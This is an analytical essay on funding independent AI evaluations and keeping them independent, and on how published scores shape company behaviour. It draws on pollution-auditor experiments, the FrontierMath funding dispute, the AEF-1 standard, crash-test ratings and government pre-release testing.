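Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make outside evaluations useful now that leading AI companies have promised evaluators access to their operations. The August pilot illustrates the title's point, because AVERI had access that few outsiders have ever had and the public still has no score. A launch-day test could fail in the same way if a company gave outsiders access but kept a veto over what they published. The company and the tester should agree on the benchmarks, the setups and the publication date before the tester sees the model,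 when neither knows whom the result will favor.

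## Paying for outside tests and keeping the testers independent

Outside testers need access, but they also need money to pay the experts who write and grade the test items. Whoever provides that money may gain some control over what the testers do. Nigam Shah's remark that academics can find the funding for a benchmark leaves open who would provide it.

### What a test costs

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, offered its question writers $500,000 in prizes. This comes to $200 per question, not counting the organisers' time or the cost of running models.

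A physician has to write a rubric for each medical item, and in the better tests other physicians rate the answers. The table assumes a rate of $150 an hour for work on the scale of HealthBench and the NYU Langone comparison. Its last row is a 2026 assessment by METR, the non-profit testing group, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for over eleven weeks. The cost in that row assumes $300,000 a year per person.

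| Work | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing academic questions | $500,000 in prizes for 2,500 questions | $200 per question |
| Writing medical rubrics | One hour for each of 5,000 conversations | $150 per conversation, $750,000 in total |
| Physicians' ratings of one model | 100 answers, three raters, five minutes each | $3,750 per model |
| Assessment inside an AI company | 2.5 people for 11 weeks | About $160,000 |

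Only the prize money is a published figure, and the other estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Rating one more model costs little compared with writing the test, but that cost recurs with each new model. Questions also leak or go out of date, and replacing a fifth of a benchmark the size of HealthBench would cost another $150,000 a year at the same rate.

Using real patient cases adds the cost of removing identifying details, which physicians did by hand for NOHARM. Testing in more languages can also be expensive. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that speakers of languages with little digital text pay more for each unit of useful output from AI models.

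These sums are small for the industry. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies put 0.05% of their capital spending on AI into a shared fund. It estimates this at $10 million to $50 million, which is what the formula gives for one company spending $19 billion to $100 billion. At the rates assumed above, $10 million would pay for 13 sets of rubrics as large as HealthBench's. However, a company that rents its computing instead of building data centres could owe very little.

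### Who could pay

AI companies can afford outside tests, so the harder problem is how to take their money without giving them control.

| Payer | Influence on the choice of test | Influence on the result | Influence on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested company | Can commission tests its model is likely to pass | Can rehire lenient testers | Can ask for a veto in the contract |
| A pooled industry fund | Members may avoid subjects that embarrass all of them | Weak, if the fund chooses the tester | Depends on who runs the fund |
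| Philanthropy | Donors favour their own causes | Donors may own shares in AI companies | Usually indirect, through future grants |
| Government | Officials favour national priorities | Officials may want domestic companies to do well | Officials may keep results secret |
| Buyers | They test what they plan to buy | They mostly want accuracy | They may share results only with other subscribers |

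The danger of letting the tested company pay is well known from finance. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how banks paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and many securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings. An AI company could shop for a benchmark in the same way. Even if the company never asks for a false score, a tester who wants more work can choose easier items or write a kinder summary.

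Philanthropic funding avoids this direct link but can leave gaps. Kalkar and colleagues complain that plans for independent evaluators concentrate on catastrophic risks and neglect everyday uses of AI. For example, a donor who worries mainly about engineered viruses may have no interest in funding tests of whether a chatbot recognises an asthma attack.

Governments can pay for tests that nobody else will, but they may hold back the results. The institutes that tested AI agents together in 2025 called the models A and B instead of naming them in their report on fraud and leaks. Buyers have the best reason to want honest results, since a hospital that picks a poor product has to deal with the consequences. But once one hospital pays for a test and publishes the scores, others can use them for free, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

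### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside team. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. The rules allowed the regulator to disqualify dishonest auditors and barred private firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row.

These safeguards did not work well. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

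Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample had 473 factories in two industrial regions. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
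- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

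Under the old system, auditors falsely reported pollution below the legal limit in 29% of cases. Many of these reports put pollution just below the limit, which would attract less attention than a very low reading. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports under the two systems and still found the effect. Better auditors therefore don't explain the improvement, since the same auditors reported more honestly when they no longer profited from dishonesty.

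Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories made the largest reductions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so they had the most to fear from accurate reports.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An assigned auditor who is paid too little still cannot afford to take the readings. If pay rises without checks, auditors may keep the money and accept bribes as well. Re-checks do little if factories can still hire auditors known to be lenient. Other evidence from the second year, which did not come from a random comparison, suggests that paying for accuracy helped.

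### What carries over to AI

The experiment is strong evidence that companies should not choose their own testers. It also gives a reason not to rely on rotation alone. Koivula and Tlaie recommend that assessors change companies after a set period, but Gujarat's three-year limit had not prevented false reports.

Re-checking would be easy to copy. A second panel could re-grade a random fifth of a model's answers without seeing the first panel's scores. For the physicians' ratings in the cost table, this would add 60 ratings and about $750 per model. If the second panel also ran the model again, it could catch mistakes in the test setup.

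Re-checking a benchmark's scores would not reveal a biased choice of what to test. Gujarat's rules listed the pollutants auditors had to measure, each with a legal limit, but a benchmark writer has to decide whether to include head injuries, teenagers or questions in Kiswahili. Outright false scores also seem less common in AI than false readings were in Gujarat, judging by Epoch AI's repeats of companies' tests on GPQA Diamond.

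Random assignment needs enough testers who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff testing the safety of leading AI models. Hospitals and universities could add many more testers of medical advice, but a team that can judge an asthma case may know nothing about computer security.

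Money raised for the study funded the central pool in Gujarat, so factories in the new system did not pay for their auditors. A compulsory fee on AI companies would also keep a tester's income from depending on its results, but the experiment did not test such a fee. The factories also knew that the regulator could fine them or cut off their electricity. An AI company usually faces no such penalty for a bad benchmark score, so accurate scores might not improve its products as much.

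Credit ratings offer some evidence on letting buyers pay. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake. This fits the idea that who pays affects the ratings, although the two agencies may also have differed in other ways.

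### FrontierMath and mpathic

OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI built. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions. OpenAI verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding of the benchmark in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on it. Some mathematicians who had written problems had not known that OpenAI was paying. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and acknowledged that it should have negotiated harder for openness.

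When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, lower than the score OpenAI had published. OpenAI may have given the model more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems, so the gap does not show that OpenAI cheated. But OpenAI had paid for the test and could see material that its competitors could not.

Epoch AI has kept the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI. A model trained on the other solutions should do unusually well on the problems OpenAI has in full, so comparing the two scores is a useful check. It is a rough one, though. If a model solves about half the problems in each group, the standard error of the difference is

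√(0.25 / 250 + 0.25 / 50) ≈ 0.08, or about 8 points.

A gap of less than about 15 points could therefore be luck.

By paying for FrontierMath, OpenAI got early access and, for a time, its funding was kept quiet, but nobody has shown that it chose the problems to suit its own models. Epoch AI could have asked for a contract that named the funder from the start and let the mathematicians keep all the solutions to themselves. OpenAI might then have refused to pay, but a smaller benchmark with another funder would still have been more useful for comparing companies.

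The company mpathic, which works on the safety of AI conversations, has a different conflict of interest. It consults for leading AI labs and also publishes a benchmark of their models. It probably learns a lot about how chatbots fail from consulting, but it could lose a client by giving its model a low score. A high score for a client's model would look suspicious even if mpathic deserved trust.

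Koivula and Tlaie recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. A milder remedy is to list the tester's clients beside a benchmark's scores and pay an unconnected panel to regrade a sample of the answers.

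### Testers who take no fee

Refusing payment does not make a tester fully independent. METR runs on donations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Brundage and colleagues, who include METR staff, point out that outside assessors need companies' cooperation to test future models. Assessors may therefore feel pressure to soften a harsh finding even when nobody asks them to.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, reveal that Anthropic had made cuts and explain whether its findings depended on the missing material.

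Anthropic had even more control over an earlier summary, which covered Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. The assessment relied largely on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, but METR also ran some of its own tests during ten business days of access.

In an earlier assessment of several companies, METR tried not to invite striking comparisons between them, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This may have been a reasonable concession in exchange for access to confidential information. People who run a benchmark cannot make the same concession, because a benchmark's purpose is to compare models.

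Adan and colleagues count a grant as under the evaluator's control if the donor cannot withdraw it during the funded period, but they count credits from a company for using its models as only partly under the evaluator's control. They applied this approach to 12 African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding and model access never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from their definition, which requires an independent evaluator to be able to run and continue its tests without a provider's approval. The result is still a useful warning for a hospital in Nairobi that accepts free credits from the company whose chatbot it is testing.

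Anyone can avoid some of this pressure by testing the public product, as the Mount Sinai team did with ChatGPT Health. Buying ordinary access at the advertised price would be safer than accepting credits for most medical benchmarks.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of organisations that test AI systems, including METR and Transluce, the non-profit behind the mental health simulations. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its own *Governance* page. On 4 December 2025, the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations.

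SecureBio, a member that tests whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons, has described how it applies the standard.

| Subject in AEF-1 | What the evaluator should have or do |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Enough access, computing and time for the test |
| Control (clause 2.2) | Freedom from organisational or financial control by the company being tested |
| Conflicts (clause 2.4) | Disclosure of relevant conflicts, including competitors' shareholdings and staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor |
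| Autonomy | Control over the methods, analysis and presentation of results |
| Methods and results | Enough detail for readers to interpret the findings |
| Sensitive information | Protection of secrets without hiding unfavourable results |

Clause 2.2 does not forbid payment. SecureBio charges some companies for the cost of its assessments and takes no money from others. It discloses which arrangement applied and refuses any payment that depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to favor a company, but the company can still decide whether to hire SecureBio again.

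SecureBio lets companies identify confidential business information in a report before publication, but they have no right to hide poor performance. SecureBio also says whether any cuts affect its conclusions. In practice, it can be hard to separate confidential information from evidence of poor performance, because details of how a model failed may help a competitor and may also be the most useful evidence for customers.

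The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets stricter conditions for testers who work inside AI companies. It would bar frontier AI companies from owning or governing an evaluation organisation, and bar the organisation from having other significant business with these companies or accepting payment that depended on its findings. The ban on other business would be a problem for a consultant like mpathic if the firm sought such work, but the letter does not cover benchmarks of public products.

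### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) sharply criticizes the Forum's approach to independence. It maps connections between AI companies, wealthy investors, the Forum's members and charities linked to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with donations). Some investors in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

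These links establish a conflict of interest but don't prove that any donor changed a result. It also isn't obvious which way a donor would be biased. Someone who owns shares in an AI company might prefer good news about its models, while someone who funds evaluators out of fear of AI might prefer bad news. Bak-Coleman's main concern is whether the public will trust the system. METR's own policy includes a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

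People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard has serious gaps.

The checklist covers people who work for the company during the evaluation, but it has no specific question about those who recently left or are discussing a job there. One person on METR's Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source. Another person had consulted for OpenAI before co-writing Transluce's mental health study, which tested an OpenAI model.

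AEF-1 could easily close this gap by adopting a period like that of the scientific journal *PNAS*, which Bak-Coleman notes treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and evaluators, in either direction. But trained evaluators are scarce, so a ban on everyone who had recently worked for an AI company would exclude much of the available expertise. A sensible rule would require evaluators to disclose past jobs and bar anyone negotiating with a company from helping to assess it.

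**Competitors' stakes.** Clause 2.2 of AEF-1 covers control by the company being tested but not by its competitors. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would assess it from the inside. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still has its shares, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not necessarily prevent the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

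The Forum's later letter partly closes this gap by ruling out ownership or control by any frontier AI company, though it could still allow a small shareholding. Heart specialists have a stricter rule for their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on recommendations that affect that product.

**Donors and future access.** Bak-Coleman also objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies and that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Evaluators could publish their large donors' known investments, although tracing every shareholding would be expensive. Disclosure would do little about future access, because METR would have the same reason to be polite to Anthropic even if readers knew it wanted to work with the company again. Only a right to return that the company could not withdraw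 would remove that reason.

### Letting companies pay but not choose

Several proposals from 2026 would bring AI closer to the Gujarat system. Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay compulsory fees into a fund. A separately governed administrator would then choose and pay a qualified evaluator for each assessment. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a lack of expertise, but it could not pick a replacement.

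Part of the fund would go into a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block its use. Anyone who owned shares in the tested company, or had a close relative who did, would have to step aside. Two of the people who wrote the proposal work for Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI, so they could benefit from a larger market for evaluations.

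The proposal differs from the Gujarat system in how it sets the price. Evaluators would bid, and the administrator would compare costs only among bids that met the technical requirements. This should prevent the cheapest tester from winning automatically. But price competition had helped make Gujarat's audits worthless, so a fixed fee based on the real cost of the work would be safer.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also calls for a neutral body to assign evaluators, but companies would choose whether to join and pay the fees. A voluntary scheme would be easier to start, but the companies with the most to hide could stay out, or leave after a bad result. Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, provide the initial money for their fund and that an independent non-profit run it. The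 fund would still depend on companies' willingness to contribute.

Companies already pay for oversight in other industries. Kalkar and colleagues point out that US drug makers have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and that public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. These examples show that regulators can collect the money without having each company hire its own reviewer. The reviews could still be biased, because a regulator can come to depend on an industry's fees.

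The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms, shows the risk of relying on a funder's goodwill. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust to support the board over six years and could not take it back. This protected the board from a sudden cut, but the board still depends on Meta for more money when the trust runs low. A benchmark funded this way would become more vulnerable as renewal approached.

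These proposals mainly concern assessments that need confidential access. A medical benchmark of public chatbots could start with a simpler arrangement, in which a fund pays a fixed fee to a hospital team with no ties to the companies, then pays another team to re-grade a fifth of the answers.

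## How a published score changes what companies say and do

Even a valid, secure and independent outside benchmark changes nothing unless somebody acts on the scores. Adam Rodman wanted AI companies to hold themselves to the results. Customers and governments can also make a bad score cost companies money, whether or not the companies agree.

| Route | Who has to act | What a bad score costs | How a company can avoid the cost |
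|---|---|---|---|
| Public comparison | Journalists, customers and competitors | Reputation and some sales | Dispute the test or advertise a different one |
| Purchasing rules | Hospitals, law firms and public agencies | The contract | Sell to buyers with no such rule, or change the model after the sale |
| The company's own release policy | The company's managers | A delayed or restricted product | Rewrite the policy or decide that the test does not apply |
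| Law | Legislators and regulators | Fines or a ban | Describe the product so that the rules do not cover it |

### Naming companies in public

Some of the best evidence that publicity changes companies' behavior comes from Gender Shades, an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Researchers tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of members of parliament, and named the companies in the published results. The products were about 99% accurate for white men but wrong about as many as 35% of darker-skinned women.

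Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

The researchers also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, although their overall error rates were only 8.7% and 6.6%. Both companies could have read the first audit and fixed the same problem in their own products, but apparently they had not, or not very well. This suggests that a company responds mainly when it is named in the results. A benchmark meant to change companies' behaviour should therefore test every major product and name it, unlike the government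 institutes' joint test, which called its models A and B.

The comparison does not prove that the audit caused the improvement. The named companies were not a random sample, and they may already have been working on new versions. Amazon and Kairos had no earlier scores on the benchmark, so they too could have been improving from a worse starting point. The comparison also covered only five companies.

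The second test used the same photographs as the first, so the scores might overstate how much the products had improved on other faces. The problem was also fairly easy to define and fix, since each photograph had one expected answer and a company could train its software on a wider range of faces. A chatbot's bad advice about head injuries may be harder to correct without making it tell everyone to go to hospital.

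### Crash tests that car makers called impossible

European car buyers once had even less information than chatbot users have now, because cars had to pass basic legal crash tests but nobody published the results. Euro NCAP, a crash-test programme backed by motoring and consumer groups and the UK and Swedish governments, released its first ratings on 4 February 1997. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* describes what followed.

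The programme tested seven small cars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars out of four, four other cars got two, and the Rover 100 got one. Leading manufacturers complained that the tests were so severe that no car could get four stars. Five months later, the Volvo S40 got four, which made that claim hard to maintain.

The AA, a British motoring organisation, reports that the Rover 100 went off sale a few months after its one-star result. The bad publicity probably contributed, but the car's basic design dated from 1980 and Rover might have dropped it soon anyway.

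By 2017, nine out of ten new cars sold in Europe had a Euro NCAP rating, and manufacturers supported the development of new tests. Global NCAP, which promotes crash testing around the world, links the programme to more than 78,000 saved lives. That figure estimates all car occupant deaths prevented between 1998 and 2015, so it appears to include the effects of better roads, stricter policing and other changes as well as those of the programme.

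Car makers don't have to take part, but their cars may be tested anyway. Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* explains that each member organisation sponsors at least one test a year, usually of a model important in its own market. Manufacturers also often ask for tests of their own cars. If a manufacturer nominates a car that is not yet on sale, Euro NCAP requires publication within six months of the first deliveries to customers. If the car still has no rating six months after the first registrations, a member can take over the sponsorship, so the manufacturer can't keep the car out of the ratings by stalling.

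Outside testers of chatbots could likewise accept nominations from companies, set a publication date in advance, and test popular products whose makers did not volunteer. Testing chatbots would also be much cheaper than testing cars. Euro NCAP spent about €160 million on 630 ratings in its first 20 years, or roughly €250,000 per rating, not counting the cars. Having three physicians rate 100 of a chatbot's answers would cost a few thousand dollars.

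Crash ratings had such influence partly because buyers could understand them. Few people know what a score of 62 on HealthBench means, and people who use a free chatbot don't compare it with others in a showroom, as car buyers do. Journalists and hospitals are more likely to read a benchmark's results than patients are.

### Strengthening only one side of the car

In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American group funded by insurers, introduced a test that imitates a car's front corner hitting a tree or pole. Only a quarter of the car's width hit a barrier, at 40 mph. The impact was always on the driver's side, because many people drive alone.

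Manufacturers responded quickly. By 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating, "good". For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. One would have earned a rating of "good", three "acceptable", two "marginal" and one "poor".

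The Toyota RAV4 was the one rated poor. The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the passenger's side than it had into the driver's side, and a door came open. When engineers removed the bumper covers, the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue looked different on the two sides. The Subaru Forester looked the same on both sides but still protected the passenger less well than the driver.

IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more cars sooner, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. But a passenger who saw the rating could easily have assumed that it covered both front seats.

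The engineers found no such gap in an older test, in which the barrier covers 40% of the car's width. They tested the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V on the passenger's side, and both did well. IIHS explains that many models are sold worldwide, and that testers in countries where people drive on the left crash the opposite side of the car. Manufacturers had no such reason to strengthen both sides for the newer test, because only IIHS ran it. This is a good argument for having several institutions write tests, provided the tests don't all check the same thing.

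Designing for the test still saved lives. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared deaths in frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. After adjusting for vehicle type, weight and driver characteristics, it found that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The risk was 11% lower for drivers of cars rated acceptable and 5% lower for those rated marginal.

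The adjustments may not have removed every difference between people who bought safe cars and those who did not. On the other hand, the crash records did not identify small-overlap crashes, so the study had to include every kind of frontal crash. The effect on small-overlap crashes, which the test imitates, was probably larger than the effect the study measured. IIHS later added a passenger-side test, and by 2023 nearly every vehicle it tested did well on both sides.

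AI companies will also train their models for any benchmark that affects sales. A chatbot may then learn to handle the man on warfarin who hit his head but not similar patients. Testers could check for this with a small private set of related cases, such as an elderly person on a blood thinner who mentions a fall and a headache but not a blow to the head. A chatbot that did well on the familiar cases and badly on these would be like the RAV4, which did well in the driver-side crash test but badly when the passenger side was tested.

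### When silence looks bad

Supporters of voluntary testing often argue that once one company takes part, the others look as if they have something to hide. Economists have a simple model of this, called unravelling. Suppose five companies' chatbots score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on the same outside test, and each company knows its own score and decides whether to publish it.

Suppose five companies have chatbots that would score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. If none of them publishes its score, buyers can only assume that each chatbot is about average, or 70. The company with 90 gains by publishing. Buyers then expect an average of 65 from the remaining four, so the companies with 80 and 70 publish too. The last two average 55, which gives the company with 60 a reason to publish. Only the company with 50 stays silent, and buyers can guess that its score is the lowest.

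The model depends on buyers knowing about the test and noticing which companies are missing from it. It also depends on there being only one test. When there are many, a company can publish its best result and leave out the rest, and few people will notice.

For example, suppose five equally good chatbots take ten unrelated tests, and each has a one in five chance of coming first on any of them. The probability that a particular chatbot comes first at least once is

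1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

Nearly every company could then truthfully advertise a first place. The actual share would differ because real tests overlap and real chatbots are not equally good, but companies face the same temptation to cite whichever test favors them. A company that sells a specialist medical chatbot can already cite NOHARM, where clinical tools did well, while a company with a general model can cite the NYU Langone comparison.

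If ten hospitals each publish a separate ranking, they may find more kinds of failure than one hospital would, but companies can then choose which of the ten rankings to advertise. A test suite shared by several institutions could avoid this by publishing all its results together on the same day. It could also let companies use its name in advertisements only if they print the overall score and the lowest score from any site.

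### Buyers who set a minimum score

A hospital can refuse to buy a chatbot that scores badly, and it needs neither a new law nor the company's agreement to do so. The company then loses a contract, which is a more definite loss than bad publicity. But setting a minimum score is difficult.

Suppose a hospital requires a chatbot to score at least 90% on 100 private questions about emergencies. A chatbot with a true accuracy of 87% should fail, but it has about a 23% probability of passing by chance. If the company is allowed five attempts, each with new questions, the probability of passing at least once rises to about 74%. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, the probability of passing on a single attempt is less than 1%.

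Hospitals should therefore limit the number of attempts and use a large enough test, which is easier if several of them share the cost. They also need terms for after the sale, because AI companies update their models often. A contract could require a new test after each major update and let the hospital cancel if the score falls below the minimum.

Governments are large buyers too. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* notes that the original version of the FRONTIER Act, a US bill on advanced AI, would have stopped states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers but still let them set rules for their own purchases. So a state hospital system could have required an outside score for AI it bought, even where the state could not impose an audit.

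Purchasing rules do little to protect people who use a free chatbot at home. The man on warfarin doesn't sign a contract, and no hospital buyer has checked the product for him. Publicity, the company's own policy and the law matter more in his case.

### Companies' own release policies

Several AI companies already have outsiders test new models before release, but the companies decide what follows from the results.

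OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outsiders tested GPT-5 for dangerous abilities, such as planning laboratory work with viruses. These tests supplemented OpenAI's own under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. The company also asked outsiders to review its methods before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. It changed some of its tests in response, published a list of the recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. A company that had to explain its rejections publicly would find it harder to ignore a recommendation without a good reason.

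OpenAI also keeps a good deal of control. One contract excerpt requires testers to get its written approval before they publish, and treats the output of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports for secrets and factual accuracy, and that no payment depends on the results. Under another excerpt, findings about publicly released versions are not confidential if they appear in non-commercial research. Testers may therefore have more freedom after the launch, when their results can no longer affect the decision to release.

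The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, similarly wants outside assessments to add to companies' internal ones rather than replace them. It lets companies choose when to bring in outsiders and how much to ask of them. It also admits that the lack of common technical standards makes results hard to compare. Outside testing on these terms can improve a company's decisions, but it doesn't provide the shared benchmark Rodman asked for.

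Sometimes an outside test confirms a risk that a company has already disclosed. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models some extra access at the start. It said the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the two models' cyber abilities. The result would make it harder for OpenAI to justify lowering that rating later, though it did not force OpenAI to adopt it.

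AI companies have a mixed record of holding themselves to past promises. In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including one to have outsiders attack their models in search of weaknesses. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept them. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed much later than the others.

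The companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect their models' weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had published, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Just one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and some of the 11 hardly develop models at all. The White House had created no way to monitor the promises, so outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept one.

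### Fixing the threshold first

A company could make a much stronger promise by naming an outside test, a minimum score and a consequence before it sees its result. For example, it could promise not to release a health chatbot that sends patients home in more than 2% of the emergencies on a particular hospital group's private test. No AI company is known to have made such a promise about a consumer health chatbot.

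OpenAI's response to the Mount Sinai study shows why it matters that companies say in advance what result on an outside test would be unacceptable. OpenAI disputed the test, but it had never named such a result, so nobody could hold it to one.

Even a threshold set in advance can be too easy. A company can privately run a public benchmark such as HealthBench to estimate its score, then promise to reach a slightly lower score. It can also choose a test on which its models have always done well. Both problems are smaller if the outsiders set the threshold and keep the test items private, as long as they can justify the threshold. Missing 2% of emergencies could be unacceptable for a chatbot that replaces a call to a doctor, but reasonable for one that people use instead of a search engine.

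Companies might object that a new test could be faulty, and that a rigid promise would then keep a good product from patients. That concern is fair, given the faults in SWE-bench Verified and the physics benchmarks. The promise could allow an appeal to a panel independent of the company, with the reasons published whichever side wins.

### Government testing in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reviews leading models for the US government before release. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, by May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in the scheme. Companies often supply versions with weaker safeguards, or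 none, to let testers see what the models can do.

The announcement contains no scores, and NIST did not say how many of the results it had published. CAISI focuses on national security, so it has good reasons for secrecy. But customers cannot use an unpublished result to check what a company says about its product.

The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* notes that the testing agreements have no statutory basis, that companies can withdraw at any time, and that CAISI cannot block a release. A company that refused would mainly risk harm to its reputation and perhaps stricter laws. All five companies joined, which fits the argument that one company's participation puts pressure on the rest. However, The Next Web attributes the expansion to five companies largely to alarm about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and to the prospect of a presidential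 order, so the three newcomers may have been responding more to the government than to their competitors.

In August 2026, leading companies made another voluntary agreement to let the government review certain models for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the rules would stay unpublished and appeared to leave out open-weight models. Without published thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed comfortably, barely passed or was never reviewed.

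A separate agreement with the White House asks companies to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December 2026. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the agreement as nonbinding. According to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it on 29 September and face no penalty if they miss the deadline. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

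The deadlines make this agreement easier to check than the promises of 2023, since it will be clear on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But each company hires its own auditor, as polluting factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. An audit of safety procedures may also give the public no information about how a model answers medical questions.

### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

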